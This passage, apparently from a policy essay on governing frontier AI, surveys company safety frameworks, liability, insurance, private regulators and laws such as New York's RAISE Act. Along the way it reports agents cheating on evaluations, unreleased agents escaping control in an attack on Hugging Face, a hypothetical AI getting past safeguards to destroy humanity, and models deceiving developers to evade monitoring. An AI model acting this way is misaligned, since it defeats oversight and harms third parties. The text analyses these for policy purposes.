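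Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But their monitor may have missed some cases, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

Better measurement would not settle who does the measuring. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Later that day OpenAI changed the figure to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of performance. That may well be right, but Fortune had to compare archived copies of the page to trace the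 change, and customers had no independent figure to check OpenAI's against.

### Adoption under pressure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread because buyers could see the benefit. Buyers don't create the same demand for methods that mainly protect other people, such as safeguards against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

Even if a safety method is easy to adopt, some developers may not use it. Some think the danger is exaggerated, and anyone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards away. Companies that adopt a method may later find it burdensome, for example if it would delay a release when a rival is about to launch. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.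 That delay was a real sacrifice, but one company's delay does not slow the others.

### Can safety work backfire?

Safety research might make a catastrophe more likely. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could survive advanced AI. Scientists might never produce extremely powerful systems, or people might ban research into them. If such systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%.

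Preventing accidents may make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and by 2040 the industry has built a system that gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity. They call the lost chance of a ban a hidden opportunity cost of safety research.

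Whether this cost outweighs the benefit depends on three quantities: the chance q that the accident would lead to a lasting ban, the amount r by which the ban would reduce existential risk, and the amount s by which the safety technology reduces later existential risk. Preventing the accident raises existential risk only if qr is greater than s. If q is 5% and r is 20 percentage points, then qr is one percentage point, and a technology that reduces later risk by more than that is worth having even without counting the people in the city it would protect.

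In the story of 2030, s is zero because the later system gets past the safeguard. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that preventing small accidents teaches engineers how to prevent large ones, which would make s higher. They also doubt that q is high, because companies can pass off a small accident as a glitch, a huge one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning. The Hugging Face incident fits this doubt so far, since it alarmed some executives but has not led to a ban.

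Sterri and Skjelbred also object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of an uncertain ban. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they want anyone to cause accidents, or to allow them in the morally relevant sense. They want more effort to go into using the accidents that do happen to bring about policy. Their original paper also counts near-accidents. On that reading, their proposal conflicts little with safety research, because tests that expose dangerous behaviour can supply the alarming evidence without harming anyone.

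Cappelen and colleagues raise a different worry that is harder to answer, predicting that if developers ever gained reliable control over their systems, they would use that safety to build more powerful ones. Sterri and Skjelbred's point about RLHF suggests this has already happened, since a method for making models behave helped create the industry now racing to build stronger ones. This is a reason to favour research that reveals danger over research that mainly improves products, and to want a limit on the speed of development that does not depend on how confident developers feel.

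### Safety outside the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a model can be safe in itself. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. A model asked to draft a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, because the sender adds the link later. Training the model to refuse such requests would block honest users while barely slowing criminals.

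They advise putting most defences against misuse where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and web browsers. They also want outsiders, whose incentives differ from the developer's, to lead the search for dangerous capabilities. This gives lawmakers a reason to regulate particular uses and fund defence rather than rely on a certificate that a model is safe. Buterin's programme fits well with this view.

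Filtering customers' use of a model works better against misuse than against loss of control. Mills reports that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so no such filter could have helped. Some people at the companies now propose to keep the most capable models internal and sell only limited access, which would give a few firms abilities that nobody else has. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Safety therefore also depends on what agents on the developer's own computers may connect to, who watches them and who can switch them off. The companies still mostly decide these things themselves.

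## Company promises, liability, insurance and private regulators

Even where no law specifies how careful an AI developer must be, its public promises, the fear of having to pay damages, insurers' conditions, or rules set by government-licensed private regulators may push it to take care. Supporters say these mechanisms can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. Each has its own weakness, though, and fixing it usually requires some help from the state.

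### Promises to governments

A public promise works through reputation. A company announces what it will do and loses trust if it breaks the promise, so the promise works only if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

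In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that they had met them. On average, a company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI passed 83% and Apple 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

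A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. A high score is also ambiguous, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising anything. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress.

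At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Twenty companies signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories it names, had published no framework by late 2025.

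Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They concede that low marks may be natural in such a young industry, but the marks are harder to excuse given that a company could score 54% by copying the best practice already found among its peers.

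Much of the problem with company promises is their wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who would decide. Several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

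The grades also apply only to what companies wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews. Frameworks sometimes lead to visible action. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, but still planned to release the model broadly.

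### Anthropic and the factor of two

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. Three new versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with each version, so readers can at least see what changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

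The threshold for AI research soon faced a real test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the July version's definition. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than double. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator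 implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. A threshold of exactly two is a poor trigger when the measurement is that uncertain. An honest company could conclude that it was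 on either side of the threshold, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to choose the convenient side.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended share filing that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

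In August, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic's conduct counts partly against this prediction, because it declared that it had crossed a threshold although METR had judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Outside scrutiny may have contributed to the declaration, which came five days after METR published.

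The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other developers, which is a serious reason because publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race worse. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR, which in turn relies on Anthropic for access. METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic, however. In May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew on a staff survey with too small a sample.

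### When companies hold back

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Both companies said they will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

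The companies showed real restraint, but restraint was easy in this case. They rely on secure communications as much as anyone, and publishing an attack would have brought them outrage and little profit. They also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld only the results and defended the research itself, arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

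Other voluntary steps cost companies more, because delaying a product means giving up revenue. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses, and pausing releases does not by itself slow the training of stronger models.

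The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot has since published the weights, so others can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Amodei thinks such examples spread. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff and rivals copy those practices to compete. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is his own account, and greater interest doesn't mean the companies adopted the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for the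 leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's share prospectus shows a limit of the strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also describes recursive self-improvement there as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A developer in that position can keep promises about testing and disclosure but has much less reason to keep a promise to slow down.

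### Liability

Under tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm, victims can sue whoever injured them. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a selfish reason to prevent it, so liability doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Officials don't have to know which precaution is best, because the developer can choose the cheapest one that works.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. It saves society $20 million on average, so it is worth buying. A company that could pay the full $1 billion would also save $20 million on average and would buy it. But a company worth $200 million can lose no more than $200 million, so the precaution saves it only 2% of that, or $4 million, and the company does better by skipping it.

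Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it lacks the assets to pay what a court might award. If a company's assets A are smaller than the damage an accident would cause, it will buy a precaution that costs c and cuts the chance of the accident by d only if d × A is greater than c. In the example, the company would need assets of more than $500 million to find the precaution worth buying.

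The calculation also assumes that victims always win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the precaution would save even the company that could pay in full just $10 million, so the company would have no financial reason to prefer it. Proof may be hard when a criminal used the model, or when several companies' systems contributed to the harm.

The largest developers are far from judgment-proof in ordinary cases. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for a $1 billion accident many times over. But the problem returns if every figure in the example is a thousand times larger. A $10 billion precaution against a $1 trillion disaster would save society $20 billion, but it would save a company with $131 billion to lose only about $2.6 billion, less than the precaution costs. Anthropic has more than its cash at stake, because its shares are worth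 more, but the gap between its potential losses and society's widens as the disaster gets larger. Liability gives no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Trout adds that companies may expect the government to rescue them after a very large accident, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Either would make a developer take less care than one would expect from its assets alone.

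Small companies can cause serious harm too. Futurism reported that Character.AI, a chatbot company that investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December, the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. But people with claims against an insolvent company generally have to share whatever is left with its other creditors. Even if they win outright in court, they may collect only a fraction of the award unless an insurer or another defendant pays.

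### Insurance

Insurance could solve this problem, because an insurer may be able to pay when the company that caused the harm can't. Whether insurance also prevents harm is a much older dispute. Anyone with full cover has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers therefore reduce harm only if their efforts to make customers careful outweigh the carelessness their cover encourages.

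The same $10 million precaution shows how this can go either way.

| Company | What the precaution saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Could pay the full $1 billion itself | $20 million | Yes |
| Worth $200 million, uninsured | $4 million | No |
| Worth $200 million, fully insured at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Worth $200 million, fully insured at a premium that reflects its precautions | $20 million | Yes |

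An insurer that charges a company the same premium whatever it does spreads the cost of accidents but makes the company less careful than it would be without insurance. If the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution, and cuts the premium by $20 million if it has, this restores the incentive that the company's limited assets had removed.

Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect its practices, refuse cover to the reckless, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout reports that insurers in various industries have done these things, but that critics have also found many failures. Some insurers charged too little in order to win market share. Others taught customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

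Trout concludes that insurance adds least for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, since market pressure already helps there. It could add the most for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. But ordinary policies typically exclude such risks, and the companies that most need the cover have little reason to buy it. If the chance of the $1 billion accident is 5%, a fair premium for full cover would be $50 million. The company worth $200 million would expect to lose only $10 million if it went uninsured.

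So Trout wants government to make insurance compulsory for a few major developers, and only for catastrophic risks. The mandate should encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care. Trout would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

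One objection to the proposal is that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout responds to this, and to the worries that insurers would become a powerful lobby and that compulsory insurance would crowd out regulation. Insurers can also pay only a limited amount, and a mutual whose members are a handful of AI companies might fail in the same disaster that ruined them. The argument is strongest for accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer but small enough for an insurer to survive. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the research.

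### Private regulators

Insurers regulate as a by-product of selling cover, but some reformers would prefer private bodies whose main job is regulation. The best-known plan comes from the law scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a scheme in which government requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. The regulators write detailed rules, and government can authorise them to collect fines.

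One danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark proposed in their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that government set the outcomes and license only regulators that achieve them. Regulators would then compete on cost and method, but could not win customers by offering less safety.

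Private regulation works well when government can measure the outcome, as it can by counting car crashes or infections. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose government wants the yearly chance of an AI disaster to stay below one in a thousand, and a lax regulator lets it rise to one in a hundred. There is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, leaving the regulator with a perfect record. Government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare it.

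Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes optional private regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise several competing private bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one. That body would check that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

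The protection from lawsuits covers only misuse. It would not apply if a company's own agents escaped its control and damaged someone's computers, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. But someone harmed by a criminal who used a certified model could not sue the developer, and the criminal might have no money to pay damages. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much safer the heightened standard makes the models.

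Ball's bargain also appeals only to developers that fear lawsuits. Suppose certification costs $20 million and a developer faces a 5% chance of a $1 billion claim over misuse. A company that could pay in full expects to lose $50 million without protection, so it joins. A company worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million and it stays out. A voluntary scheme would therefore leave the companies with the least to lose unregulated, a problem that compulsory schemes avoid.

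SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies whose certificates would help developers defend themselves in court. Two of the federal drafts now under discussion take a similar approach.

### Speed and the state

The best argument for all these arrangements is that they can adapt quickly. Ball estimates that improvements in algorithms alone raise the efficiency of AI by about 400% a year, so many more people will be able to afford a capability that is expensive now in about a year. Laws that use a fixed technical threshold to identify dangerous models soon go out of date. Ball's example is reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems step by step. Many thresholds missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. He would instead regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research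 practices. He also thinks a private body could help competitors share safety research, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of breaking competition law.

Some evidence supports the claim about speed. Anthropic revised its framework three times in ten weeks, and METR completed its investigation in eleven weeks. Few agencies work that fast. But companies and private regulators can also weaken their rules as quickly as they strengthen them.

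These arrangements also depend heavily on government. Courts decide who owes damages and enforce payment. Trout's mutual needs a government mandate, and Ball's private bodies need a law that shields their members from lawsuits. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, assumes a government powerful enough to make every AI company work with a regulator before it deploys an advanced system. Many advocates of private governance hope to avoid relying on that kind of government power.

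Company promises are becoming partly enforceable by law. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. It remains unclear what would count as a violation. For a company with $131 billion on hand, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that sum, so any real deterrent would have to come from the publicity. A developer can also reduce its exposure to fines by promising less in its framework.

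## How state regulation works and where it fails

A law can bind developers that would never sign a pledge. How firmly it binds them depends on whom it covers, what it requires, what developers must disclose, whether officials can inspect companies themselves, the penalty for a breach, and how developers can appeal. These parts depend on each other. A heavy fine doesn't deter companies if officials never learn of breaches, and a strict duty has no effect on a company the law doesn't cover.

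### New York's RAISE Act, step by step

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it.

The amended text, printed as bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), applies to general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill covers companies based anywhere if they develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York.

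A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can make the law easier to obey by promising less.

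With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

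The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control and the theft of model weights count only if they cause death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody and did little damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it under the act only if its agents' behaviour met the criteria for deception.

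The bill that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was broader on this point. It covered any case in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would probably have qualified.

**Inspection** is the weakest step. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will review incident reports and can make rules requiring more information, but the act gives it no express power to enter a company, question employees or test a model. The amended act also omits two provisions of the 2025 bill. One would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The other would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat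 the tests.

The act lets the attorney general sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims gain no new right to sue. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by ignoring its framework and releasing a model a month early. Even if it were certain to pay $3 million, it would gain $97 million. The bill's maximum of $30 million would not have deterred it either. However, the bill also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, while the act mentions only monetary penalties.

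Developers are well protected when they contest enforcement. The attorney general has to prove a violation in court, where the developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A false statement about risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The office can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register, but only after a hearing.

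| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Earned over $500 million in the previous year |
| Threshold for casualties | 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must follow its own framework |
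| Regular reports on internal use | None | Normally every three months |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments therefore let the state see more of what happens inside companies, but removed its power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The state is now preparing to enforce the remaining requirements. It opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Later that month, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI safety and enforcement unit in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026).

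### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a California bill, would have gone further than either version of RAISE. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have made developers liable for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and cloud companies to monitor their customers' AI development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

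The bill's critics had a serious case. A developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with a general-purpose model, and a company that publishes its weights cannot recall the copies. Liability for other people's misuse might have ended the release of powerful open models, on which universities and small companies depend. Engineers also disagreed about which precautions worked, so courts would have had to decide after a disaster what counted as reasonable care. In his veto message, Newsom added that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

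Supporters had replies to each point. In the bill's final version, the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled. Uncertainty about precautions is also a reason to make the developer liable for a disaster, because the developer knows more about its model than the victims do. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that regulating how people use AI can be just as onerous as regulating the models themselves, and often much more so, because the burden falls on the many organisations that use AI. Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

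Between the two bills, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed much of its advice. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for harm. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 and later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

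Defenders of light regulation think SB 53 is right to have the state find out what developers are doing first and regulate further once it has evidence. They argue that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In their view, a mistaken disclosure rule only creates some needless paperwork, while a mistaken technical standard could lock the whole industry into a bad method. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises timely disclosures for giving the state the data to address risks as they emerge.

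This is persuasive for failures that are common enough to learn from, but less so for a first catastrophe, which could happen before officials have gathered the evidence to prevent it. Transparency also does little about the race between developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Codifying those claims helps stop a rival from doing less than it promised. But a law that lets each developer set its own limits doesn't help one that would slow down if its competitors did.

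### The European Union

CSIS found that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

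These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

The delays affect a different part of the act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. Companies were due to comply by August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the deadline to December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

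The broader European law may also miss new kinds of accident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies the act's general definition of a serious incident to the Hugging Face attack. That definition would probably not have required a report, because harm to property appears to mean damage to physical objects. The Commission has recognised that the definition fits frontier models badly. Large fines make little difference if companies do not have to report such incidents.

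### The fight over state laws

Many AI companies and their allies want federal preemption, so that developers face one set of rules instead of fifty. Differences between states add work. For example, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and usually 15 days in California. But so far the states' frontier AI laws have much in common, and a company that meets the stricter deadline can meet both.

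Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal standard. In 2025 they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge the laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws could lose some federal funding.

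An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026. But the threat worked in Utah, where a Republican's bill on AI safety and transparency won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the order's effect as deterrence rather than prohibition.

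During 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would suspend state laws for three years under a federal framework. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would still override state laws but would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three federal proposals of early December would leave stronger state laws in place. After the Democrats' gains in the midterms, Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

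The states' main advantage is that they have passed laws and Congress has not. Federal preemption would probably reduce safety if it removed those laws and put little in their place. But a federal law that could stop a dangerous release might be worth the loss of several state disclosure laws.

### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

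Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners may obtain, to bar people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models. These were Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Fable, its publicly available version. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration did not clear a broad launch until July.

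In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had set out the reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Once the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, other companies had good reason to treat its requests as orders, even though no single step had created a licence. The administration also finished its "voluntary framework" in August without publishing it.

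A White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But people with very different politics agree with Conner. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reports that industry executives have said skipping the review would be risky.

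This system can keep a model off the market, which is where the RAISE Act is weak, but it is weak in almost every other respect. Whether it covers a closed model depends on whether the model has state-of-the-art hacking ability, and companies and officials may judge that differently. It exempts open models from American companies, and the public cannot read the standard a model must meet.

Appeal is especially difficult for a company that gives in to a government request, because it has no formal order to challenge. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in a statute. Congress could pass a proper licensing law, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) warns that it remains unclear whether model weights count as protected speech. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting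 White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the new vetting has left some in the industry yearning for predictable regulation of the kind President Biden favoured.

### Using laws that already exist

Officials can also act under general laws that predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena gives investigators access that the RAISE Act does not expressly provide. Deception law can also make a voluntary promise binding, since a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be misleading its customers.

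Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

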